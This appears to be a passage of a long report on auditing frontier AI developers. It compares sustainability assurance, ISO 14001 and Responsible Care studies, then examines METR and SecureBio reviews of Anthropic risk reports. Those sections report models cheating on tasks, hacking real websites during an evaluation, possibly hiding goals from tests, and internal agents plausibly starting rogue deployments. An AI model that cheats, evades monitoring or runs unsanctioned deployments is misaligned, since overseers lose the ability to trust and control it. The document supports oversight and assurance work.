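For most of its history, sustainability assurance has been voluntary, so researchers could compare companies that bought it with companies that didn't. *Assurance on Sustainability Reports* (Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua, 2009) covers 2,113 companies from 31 countries that published sustainability reports between 2002 and 2004. It models first whether a company buys assurance, then which assurer it chooses. The results support the view that companies buy assurance to make their reports more credible and build their reputations.

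The choice of assurer also varies by country. Among the 136 companies covered in *Causes and Consequences of Choosing Different Assurance Providers* (2009), those from countries with weaker governance systems were more likely to choose one of the four largest accounting firms. Perhaps a well-known firm's reputation partly makes up for the weaker legal protection readers have in those countries.

Investors may reward companies for assurance. US companies with assured reports had a lower cost of equity capital, the return that shareholders demand, according to Casey and Grenier's *Understanding and Contributing to the Enigma of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Assurance in the United States* (2015).

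That doesn't mean assurance lowered the cost. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are well run and have a cost of capital of 8%, while the other 50 are badly run and have a cost of 10%. If 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the badly run ones buy assurance, the buyers average 8.4% and the others 9.6%. The gap is 1.2 percentage points even though assurance had no effect. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as size and profits, but it is much harder to adjust for how well a company is run.

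Which explanation is right matters for AI policy. If good companies are simply more likely to buy assurance, readers can still learn something from a company's choice to buy it, as in the disclosure models discussed earlier. But they can't learn this once a law makes every company buy it, as Illinois will do for large frontier developers. Compulsory assurance is worth its cost only if the assurer's work finds errors or leads companies to behave better, and the studies of voluntary buyers can't show whether it does.

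### Do assurers check the substance?

Critics have argued that sustainability assurance does little for the public because managers control it. O'Dwyer and Owen (2005), in *Assurance statement practice in environmental, social and sustainability reporting*, analysed the assurance statements in reports shortlisted for UK and European reporting awards in 2002. They found that managers had a large degree of control over the assurance process, and questioned how far it made companies more accountable to outsiders. Accountants in particular tended to be cautious and to concentrate on whether the data were accurate and consistent. Assurance of ordinary reports was probably no better, since the reports studied had been shortlisted for awards.

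A company that sets the scope of the assurance can have its water figures checked but not its claims about how it treats workers. It can then print the assurer's name in a report whose most doubtful claims nobody has examined. The company usually also pays the assurer.

ISSA 5000 addresses part of this criticism. Before accepting the work, assurers have to consider whether the scope is appropriate. The standard warns against a scope that covers good news and leaves out bad news, or that omits information important to readers' decisions. Assurers should also ask whether the company chose certain information because it was easy to assure. Once work has begun, avoiding a qualified conclusion is not a good reason for the company to remove a topic.

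These rules would prevent some obvious tricks by an AI developer, such as seeking assurance on its nine good biology results and leaving out the other three. They still allow a company to commission assurance on only part of its report, and they depend on the assurer being willing to turn down a client.

The reply to the charge that assurers neglect substance is weaker. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer must do substantive tests where the risk of error is highest. For other important disclosures, whatever the assessed risk, the assurer must "consider the need" for such tests but may decide against them. Neither rule applies to limited assurance.

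### What the EU now requires

The European Union has made limited assurance compulsory for large companies' sustainability reports, and it originally planned to consider moving to reasonable assurance later. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify the rules removed that possibility, according to *Omnibus package* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator.

EU governments adopted the final text of the Omnibus I directive on 24 February 2026. The sustainability reporting rules now cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, with separate thresholds for companies based outside the EU (Regulation Tomorrow, *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification*, 2026). The directive came into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the reporting changes into national law (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive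 published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026).

Limited assurance remains mandatory for the companies still covered. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026) says the EU must adopt a standard for it by 1 July 2027, instead of the original deadline of 1 October 2026. The Commission no longer has to adopt a standard for reasonable assurance. Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* says this requirement was dropped to avoid more cost and complexity for companies.

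The EU therefore settled for the lower level of assurance, even though many claims in these reports concern things a meter can measure. Its reason was the burden on companies. A large frontier developer can bear that burden, so the EU's choice is a weak precedent for doing less when auditing AI developers in Illinois, where the law leaves the level open.

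## Whether a sound process shows a good result

An assessor who has tested the invented developer's controls and found few faults still knows nothing directly about harm. Anyone who takes the assessor's opinion as a sign that the models are safe is reasoning roughly like this:

1. The procedure is well designed.
2. Staff followed it.
3. Procedures of this kind reduce harm.
4. Therefore, harm is probably low.

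Judging whether a process is well designed is harder than checking whether staff followed it. An assessor can spot an obvious flaw, such as an alert rule that names no deputy, but can't tell from reading a framework whether its tests would catch most dangerous models. That requires knowing how similar tests have performed elsewhere, so confidence in the design depends largely on the claim that procedures of this kind reduce harm.

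An assessor who is 90% sure of each of the three premises can be only about 73% sure that all three hold, assuming the doubts are independent.

Even if all the premises hold, harm may not be low. Suppose a safety procedure halves injuries. A factory that would have had 20 injuries a year now has 10, while a factory with safer machinery and no procedure has five. The premises show that harm is lower than it would have been without the procedure, but a reader also needs to know that baseline to judge whether harm is low.

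Whether procedures reduce harm is a question that researchers can test, and they have done so most thoroughly for pollution.

### Certified factories

Much of the evidence concerns ISO 14001, an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. An outside auditor certifies that a facility has an environmental management system, meaning it sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, trains staff and audits itself. The standard sets no limit on pollution. A facility with a poor record of legal compliance can be certified, and it can keep its certification without showing that its compliance has improved. An audit of an AI developer against its own framework has much the same structure.

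In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance with air pollution rules, and estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

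The averages they report for the two groups are much closer, at 11.4% for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others. Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from their statistical adjustment, which implies that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than the rest. That may be right, but the result is reliable only if the adjustment is.

The measure also covers breaches of the procedural requirements in a facility's operating permit. A management system could plausibly help a factory file its forms on time without reducing its emissions.

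King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, measured something closer to harm. For 7,899 US manufacturing facilities between 1995 and 2001, they compared the toxic waste each one generated with the amount they would expect for its size and industry. They also separated having a management system from having a certificate, since a factory can run such a system without paying anyone to certify it. Their results, in units of roughly one standard deviation, were:

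| Comparison | Difference in environmental performance |
|---|---|
| The year after a facility had a management system | 0.08 better |
| The year after a facility had a certificate | 0.06 better, not statistically significant |
| Certified facilities against others in their industry | 0.18 worse |

An improvement of 0.08 would move a typical facility from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect of certification was not significant at the strict 1% threshold that King and colleagues used because of their large sample, but 0.06 would be borderline at the usual 5%. They warn against reading the result as proof of no effect, since most facilities had held their certificates for only a short time.

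The last row is a real case like that of the two factories. Management systems were associated with improvement, and certified facilities were more likely to have them. But a buyer who chose a certified supplier would, on average, have got a dirtier facility than a buyer who chose an uncertified one.

Other studies are more favourable to certificates. In *Covenants with weak swords*, a study of more than 3,000 facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Arocena, Orcos and Zouaghi looked at 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018 and concluded that adopting the standard helped reduce carbon emissions relative to business size. Other researchers have found no relationship. On balance, management systems of this kind probably help a little, but an assessor would want much stronger evidence to conclude that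 harm is low.

### Who seeks a certificate

Certified firms may differ from others because the certificate changed them or because they were already different, as with companies that buy sustainability assurance. Among the facilities King and colleagues studied, dirtier ones were more likely to set up a management system, and among those that had one, the dirtier were more likely to certify. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that well-run firms seek certificates. King and colleagues suggest that the dirtier facilities had more need to improve and to tell customers they were trying.

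They conclude that a certificate can identify the best firms only if weak firms would gain too little from adopting the required practices to bother. A safety standard that helped careless AI developers might therefore attract them, and the public would then be wrong to treat the certificate as a ranking.

Which of the two effects a study can detect depends on what it compares:

| Comparison | What can still mislead |
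|---|---|
| Certified and uncertified firms in one year | The firms may have differed before anyone certified them |
| The same firm before and after certification | Something else may have changed at that time, such as the law or the manager |
| The change at certified firms against the change at others | The two groups may have been on different paths anyway |
| Firms that certified because of an outside push | The push may affect harm directly |
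| Firms that a lottery selected for certification | Chance, and firms that ignore the result |

If emissions fall from 100 to 80 at certified firms and from 100 to 85 at other firms over the same years, comparing the changes attributes five of the 20 points to certification. King and colleagues estimate improvement in broadly this way, comparing each facility with its own record and removing changes common to all facilities in a given year.

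Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities would join, then used the result to adjust their estimate of compliance. Their model assumes that a facility's toxic emissions influence whether it joins but don't otherwise affect its legal compliance. They justify this by arguing that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting rather than limit the amount a facility may emit. A sceptic could reply that a factory with more emissions to control has more that can go wrong. Potoski and Prakash report that their results hold with or without the assumption about emissions, though without it the model depends on more technical assumptions.

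A lottery would be the best test. If a regulator could afford to audit only half of the firms that applied, it could choose that half at random and later compare the audited firms with the rest.

### Responsible Care, before and after outside certification

The US chemical industry provides a longer test, because it ran a safety and environmental programme for 15 years before making outside certification compulsory. Its trade association created the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress every year, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

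King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the rules covered what firms did but did not specify a level of pollution. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a firm could in principle satisfy by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. In some of the statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme helped, but they are cautious about saying that it did harm, because the difference was no longer significant when they compared each firm only with itself.

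Over the same period, the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. A member could therefore publish a large, genuine reduction and credit Responsible Care for it while improving no faster than a competitor that had never joined.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used a better method to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and looked for outside influences on whether a plant's parent company joined. They estimated that membership raised pollution intensity by 15.1%.

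The same two researchers got a different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as the outside push, reasoning that it would lead firms to join without directly affecting accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, count this among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. The same procedures may well have reduced accidents without reducing pollution, so an assessor who says that such procedures reduce harm should specify which kind of harm they mean.

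Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. Members could no longer choose whether to certify, which makes the effect of certification easier to study, although firms could still choose whether to be members. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so this study could have missed a modest benefit.

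An outside check can make firms follow their rules more closely, but if the rules don't require less pollution, there is no particular reason for pollution to fall.

Penalties may matter too. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear power industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The Institute could pass its assessments to the government regulator, which could then send its own inspectors and in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by informed outsiders. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

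### Procedures that exist only on paper

Researchers use "decoupling" to mean adopting a procedure on paper while the work goes on unchanged. The idea goes back to an article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), who argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. A hospital or school that lacks them loses legitimacy, and perhaps funding. When the structures get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them but lets its daily work diverge from them.

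A developer's written procedures can differ from its practice without anyone lying. The developer might write an incident procedure because customers ask for one, while its engineers keep handling incidents in a chat channel because that is faster. Both choices would be sensible. King and Lenox make the same point about Responsible Care, where firms could adopt the standard's outward form through either deception or naivety.

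King and colleagues cite two studies of decoupling by Westphal and Zajac. Companies adopted long-term incentive plans for their executives without really using them, and did much the same with share buyback programmes. Outside audits make this harder, but King and colleagues note that audits don't guarantee honesty or stop a firm from changing its practices once it is certified.

Decoupling among factories with ISO 14001 certificates is common enough to be visible in their pollution data. Researchers graded certified facilities by how thoroughly they had carried out the standard. The thorough ones performed better than uncertified facilities, but the rest did not, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. This is some of the best evidence that following a procedure matters, though thorough facilities may also be better run in ways unrelated to the standard. The result is also discouraging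 for outside assessors, because auditors had certified even the facilities that had barely changed.

Practice can also be better than the available evidence suggests. Many of the factories in King and colleagues' sample had working management systems before ISO 14001 existed, and certification later gave them a way to prove it. Similarly, a developer with a thin framework may have careful staff who never wrote down what they do. An assessor who finds no written procedure should still ask how the work gets done.

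A shared standard can hide differences between firms that outsiders used to see. King and Lenox argue that without one, each firm would respond to public pressure in its own way, which would help outsiders tell the serious firms from the careless ones. A shared standard also gives members a defense after an accident, because they can say they were following accepted industry practice.

### When the audit changes the work

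Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a broader criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that audits increasingly check an organisation's systems of control and rely on those systems to ensure the quality of the work. To make itself auditable, an organisation that expects such an audit sets up procedures that leave records and adopts measures that an outsider can verify. Power thought that this could reassure people without giving them much more reason to feel reassured.

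Power described two ways this can go wrong. One is decoupling, where a compliance department deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. The other is colonisation, his term for the audit's demands taking over the work. Suppose the invented developer's best testers used to spend 100 hours before each release trying anything they could think of to make a model misbehave. They found strange problems, but their notes were messy. An assessor asks for evidence that testing was complete, so the developer moves 80 of those hours to a scripted list of 500 prompts, each marked pass or fail. The records are now excellent, but the testers have only 20 hours left to look for problems nobody has listed.

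An assessor would find no decoupling at this developer, because staff follow the written procedure exactly. Colonisation is therefore more worrying than decoupling for AI, where many of the dangerous abilities may be ones nobody thought to list. The assessor can at least ask what staff stopped doing when they adopted the procedure.

Power's argument is hard to test, since almost any record can count as evidence of a ritual. It is also easy to take too far, because some paperwork does make people do things they would otherwise skip. Managers at all three certified facilities where Potoski and Prakash did interviews complained about the paperwork, yet certified facilities seem to have complied with the law more often. Managers and regulators also repeatedly told them that the external audit helped prevent deliberate shirking.

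### Signs of decoupling

An assessor looking for decoupling needs evidence that the procedure sometimes changed what happened. The most obvious evidence is a release that the procedure delayed or altered. The invented developer made 12 releases and delayed none. If a working process would delay one release in five, the chance of 12 in a row without a delay is only about 7%. If it would delay one in 20, the chance is 54%, and the lack of delays is very weak evidence of decoupling. The developer may also fix problems before the formal review, so the assessor should look for smaller effects too, such as a safeguard that engineers added after a bad test result. A year with no delays, added safeguards or repeated tests would be hard to explain if the procedure were working.

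Identical records are another sign. Some repetition is normal because staff use templates. It is more suspicious if the section on remaining risk has the same wording in all 12 files even though the models differ, and quite damning if the July file still contains the March model's name.

Interviews with staff can reveal that a procedure isn't followed in practice, even when the files suggest it is. The assessor could ask a tester and an engineer separately what happened the last time a test went badly. People who use a procedure can usually describe a particular case, including the parts that don't work well. Someone who can't describe the procedure at all has probably never used it. Reciting it word for word isn't good evidence of use either, since the person may have only just read it. New staff may give misleading answers, so the assessor should interview people who worked on the releases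 in question.

Time and money are harder to fake. If the framework implies 300 hours of expert review a month and the developer employs one reviewer, who works about 160 hours, its staff can't be doing all of it. Dates can be revealing too. If a developer should hold a review every week but filed 20 of its 52 reports in the two weeks before the assessor arrived, it probably held those reviews because the assessor was coming.

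None of these signs is proof. A developer that knows the list can fake some of them by adding a token delay or varying its wording, so the assessor should keep some checks unannounced and change them from year to year.

### Learning which procedures work

Researchers could test whether ISO 14001 and Responsible Care worked because US law already required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they took part in either program. King and Lenox note that the chemical industry is one of the most measured in the country and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without the release data, researchers would have had only the members' progress reports, which recorded steady implementation.

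Even with the figures, researchers needed many factories. A simple comparison needs about 2,450 factories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold. With six AI developers in each group, the difference would have to be at least 1.6 standard deviations, about 20 times as large, for the same chance of detection. That calculation also assumes a yearly measure of harm, which isn't available for catastrophic risk.

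An assessor of AI developers therefore has to rely largely on evidence from other industries that procedures reduce harm, and the measured benefits there are often small and depend on the type of harm. For individual controls, though, a developer can measure how often they work. Someone outside the invented developer's safety team could plant 50 dangerous conversations in the year's traffic without telling the staff who handle alerts. If staff escalated 41 of them within 24 hours, the assessor could report a catch rate of 82% for dangers like those. The rate could be much lower for dangers that nobody thought to plant.

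## What outside reviews of AI developers have examined and found

Outside reviewers of frontier AI developers have so far focused more on the developers' safety arguments than on their controls. A developer writes a report explaining why its models pose little risk, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports that conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed three such reports from Anthropic in detail.

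### How much the assessor takes on trust

How far a reader can rely on a review depends largely on how much the reviewer had to believe without checking. Brundage and colleagues build their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around this:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the assessor examines | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the peak of current practice |
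| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | No |

An assessor can rule out significant deception only at the top of this scale, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. Every review published so far therefore depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. Suppose the invented developer got a bad result on its July model and deleted the file. An assessor who read every remaining file would find a consistent record. To discover the deletion, they would need evidence the developer couldn't edit, such as a cloud provider's usage logs.

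### The pilot review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR worked on that argument for about two months to produce its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

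METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, along with a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and internal evidence about how capable Opus 4 was. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions METR's conclusions would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that the company hadn't trained the model in a way meant to silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that it knew of no capability METR couldn't reach with the access it had. Anthropic answered, but METR can't publish the answers.

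A checklist like this serves much the same purpose as the statement that managers sign for a sustainability assurer. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that they could object to any they knew were wrong.

One of the answers was wrong. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Such pressure can make the text a less faithful guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This correction was probably the most valuable result of the pilot. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, and someone who had read only the report would have had no particular reason to question the claim.

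METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and took them on trust. It also relied on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a sabotage-related breach of the company's safety policy.

To check the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. When METR published, it had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, because even if one in five of the relevant employees had known that an answer was false, an employee picked at random would have had an 80% chance of not knowing.

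METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Anthropic sometimes used evidence about complex reasoning to support conclusions that also depended on simple reasoning. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, although some issues in the final version were new. Anthropic (2025) said it largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers, but it didn't endorse every concern and chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

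METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version, so readers know where something is missing. This check is fairly easy for an outsider to do, and it is credible only when an outsider does it.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared the report on 11 February 2026. METR saw the five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

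Two of METR's ratings show that a reviewer can accept a test result and still be unsure how much it proves. Anthropic said that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in Opus 4.6, and METR agreed. Anthropic also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. METR rated itself "uncertain" about this, partly because models may recognise artificial tests and partly because people outside Anthropic's assessment had seen minor misbehaviour that the assessment missed. On its own tasks, METR counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two.

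Some of METR's ratings depended on private answers. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic review of those instead. Based on this and other information about the scans, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor. Readers of the public report haven't seen everything METR saw, so they have to trust its judgment on this.

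Anthropic also told METR that one of Anthropic's published experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at the task than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that capability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments, since the error was evidence that Anthropic's checks had missed something.

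METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but developers don't have it when they decide whether to release a model.

Another of METR's objections was about how long the conclusion would remain valid. Anthropic had listed conditions under which its assessment would also apply to later models. METR wanted it to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's. Brundage and colleagues want all audit findings to include conditions like this and to expire automatically when one fails, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

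Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six minor ones. One of the two was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which capabilities a model would need for sabotage. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the first because it concerns the report as originally received (METR, 2026). Readers of audited company accounts normally see only the corrected figures, whereas publishing both reviews shows how good the developer's reasoning was before outsiders checked it. That may be a better guide to the quality of its reports that nobody reviews.

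### A survey of 16 employees

METR published a more critical review in May 2026. It examined Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and used this as an early indicator for other fields. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The threshold was whether, within three months, the model could be turned into a full substitute for a researcher at that level, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

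METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, and some results from internal monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. One is that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as sixteen who each put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the risk was very low.

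Five of the 16 respondents had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries. Even without pressure, following up only on the worrying answers is a problem, because some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question.

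One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and included them in its statement that no participant believed the threshold was met. METR said it would be more accurate to report 15 reassuring answers and one missing. METR found the discrepancy by comparing the public sentence with the details behind it, which is ordinary audit work that needs no AI expertise.

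METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could greatly speed up research while humans still chose its direction.

METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. That absence is much better evidence than a year without a catastrophe, because a model that could automate research would probably do so for many users, and some of them would report it.

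METR expected Anthropic to correct its report by disclosing the missing answer and stating that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Anthropic had left out the word "modest". Expecting these corrections, METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review. Its objections to the survey remained, because rewording the report can't fix a survey that Anthropic has already carried out.

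### An assessment that starts from the risk

When METR reviews an Anthropic report, Anthropic has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. METR chose its own question for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether AI agents working inside frontier developers could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

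Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own evaluations and combined the results with this information and with public research. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down.

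This doesn't contradict METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because a small deployment that staff could quickly stop is much less serious than a catastrophe. But someone who read only the Anthropic reviews might not have learned that small deployments were plausible.

An independent assessment can also cover dangers that the developer left out. Anthropic's risk reports list specific ways sabotage could happen, and METR accepted in both of its sabotage reviews that low risk on each of them meant low risk overall. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) rejects that inference for a similar list in Anthropic's August 2026 report, arguing that ruling out eight listed pathways doesn't rule out everything else. His objection seems right for a claim about all risk from a model, but weaker for the narrower claim that these eight pathways are unlikely.

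Readers usually learn less, however, from an independent assessment about whether a particular developer's published statements are true. METR wrote a private report for each company, but in the public report it tried to avoid inviting salient comparisons between them, and a company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. A customer of one developer therefore learns more about the industry than about that developer. Still, METR's experience suggests that doing independent assessments improves reviews of developers' own claims, since it relied on its own tests to judge Anthropic's.

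### Chemical and biological weapons

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biosecurity risks, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a similar way. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that, for major releases, developers allow at least this kind of review, in which the assessor gets all the private data behind the developer's finding, asks follow-up questions, and then publishes its own conclusion about the risk.

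The researchers who reviewed Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, had only public evidence. They agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. But they found that Anthropic had relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power on one automated test, and estimated that human participants had received two to ten times as many resources. A reviewer with SecureBio's access could have checked this by asking Anthropic for the model's scores at several levels of computing power and seeing whether they were still rising.

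Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of this risk.

Outsiders did not formally review Anthropic's August 2026 risk report before it came out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request a review but hadn't done so. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but an outside assessor could have reported whether the models met each threshold.

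### What developers want from outside assessments

The Frontier Model Forum, the largest developers' industry body, lists three purposes for outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An outsider can confirm the developer's own work, test its safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. In the last case, the outsider is mostly helping to produce evidence, so someone else would have to verify it.

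The Forum describes three kinds of confirmation. In replication, the assessor repeats a test; in methodology review, they judge whether the test measures the right thing; and in holistic review, they judge the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. METR's reviews of Anthropic are mostly holistic. The Forum acknowledges that holistic review relies on documents, which describe the intended design and may not match what happens in operation. It also notes that a methodology review can't catch mistakes made while running a test.

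The Forum says outside assessments should complement internal safety work, and that developers may use them "where appropriate". Its approach lets developers decide when to involve an assessor and how deeply, and has them give the assessor only the minimum information necessary. This makes sense if the assessment is mainly meant to help the developer, but it is a serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to believe the developer, because the missing evidence may be what they need. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to define their own criteria and to widen their scope when they find a problem.

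The Forum allows a developer's own staff to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. These assessments could produce excellent findings, but they wouldn't be third-party verification.

### Checking the model directly

An assessor with access to a model can run some substantive tests. The most obvious is to repeat a sample of the developer's evaluations. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold.

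Suppose the invented developer reports that its July model solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks, just under its danger threshold of 50. The assessor runs each task ten times, and the model succeeds in 550 of 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the model is over the threshold. The developer could still have reported its result honestly, because a model with a true success rate of 55% would score 45 or lower in about 3% of single runs. But if the developer had run the whole test ten times and reported the lowest score, the chance of that score being 45 or lower would have been roughly 25%. The assessor should therefore ask for the results of every run.

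Replicating a developer's test result may reveal little about how capable a model is if the test is too easy for it. In March 2026, for example, METR estimated the length of task that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

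Assessors can also read the raw transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. A model might score low because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because a tool crashed halfway through, and it might score high because it cheated. A table of results doesn't show these causes, and a summary of the transcripts may omit them.

A random sample of transcripts, like a random sample of alerts, can easily miss a rare event. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic unintentionally gave models open internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, that the models hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only after a large retrospective review. An assessor who read 299 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing one of the three incidents. Using software to search all the transcripts for unexpected outside connections,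 then reading the matches, would have been far more effective.

The assessor also needs to know whether the tested model is the one people use. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, and discloses which versions it received. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. A developer could also take a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights at the time of the test and again on the servers that customers use, with the assessor watching. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights are the same, but wouldn't cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model. Developers also often compress weights before deployment, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically.

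When the fingerprints can't match, the assessor could send the same few hundred questions to the tested model and the deployed one, using an ordinary customer account for the deployed one. Large differences in the answers would need an explanation, but small ones might be due to chance, since models don't always answer the same way twice.

### The invented developer's three statements

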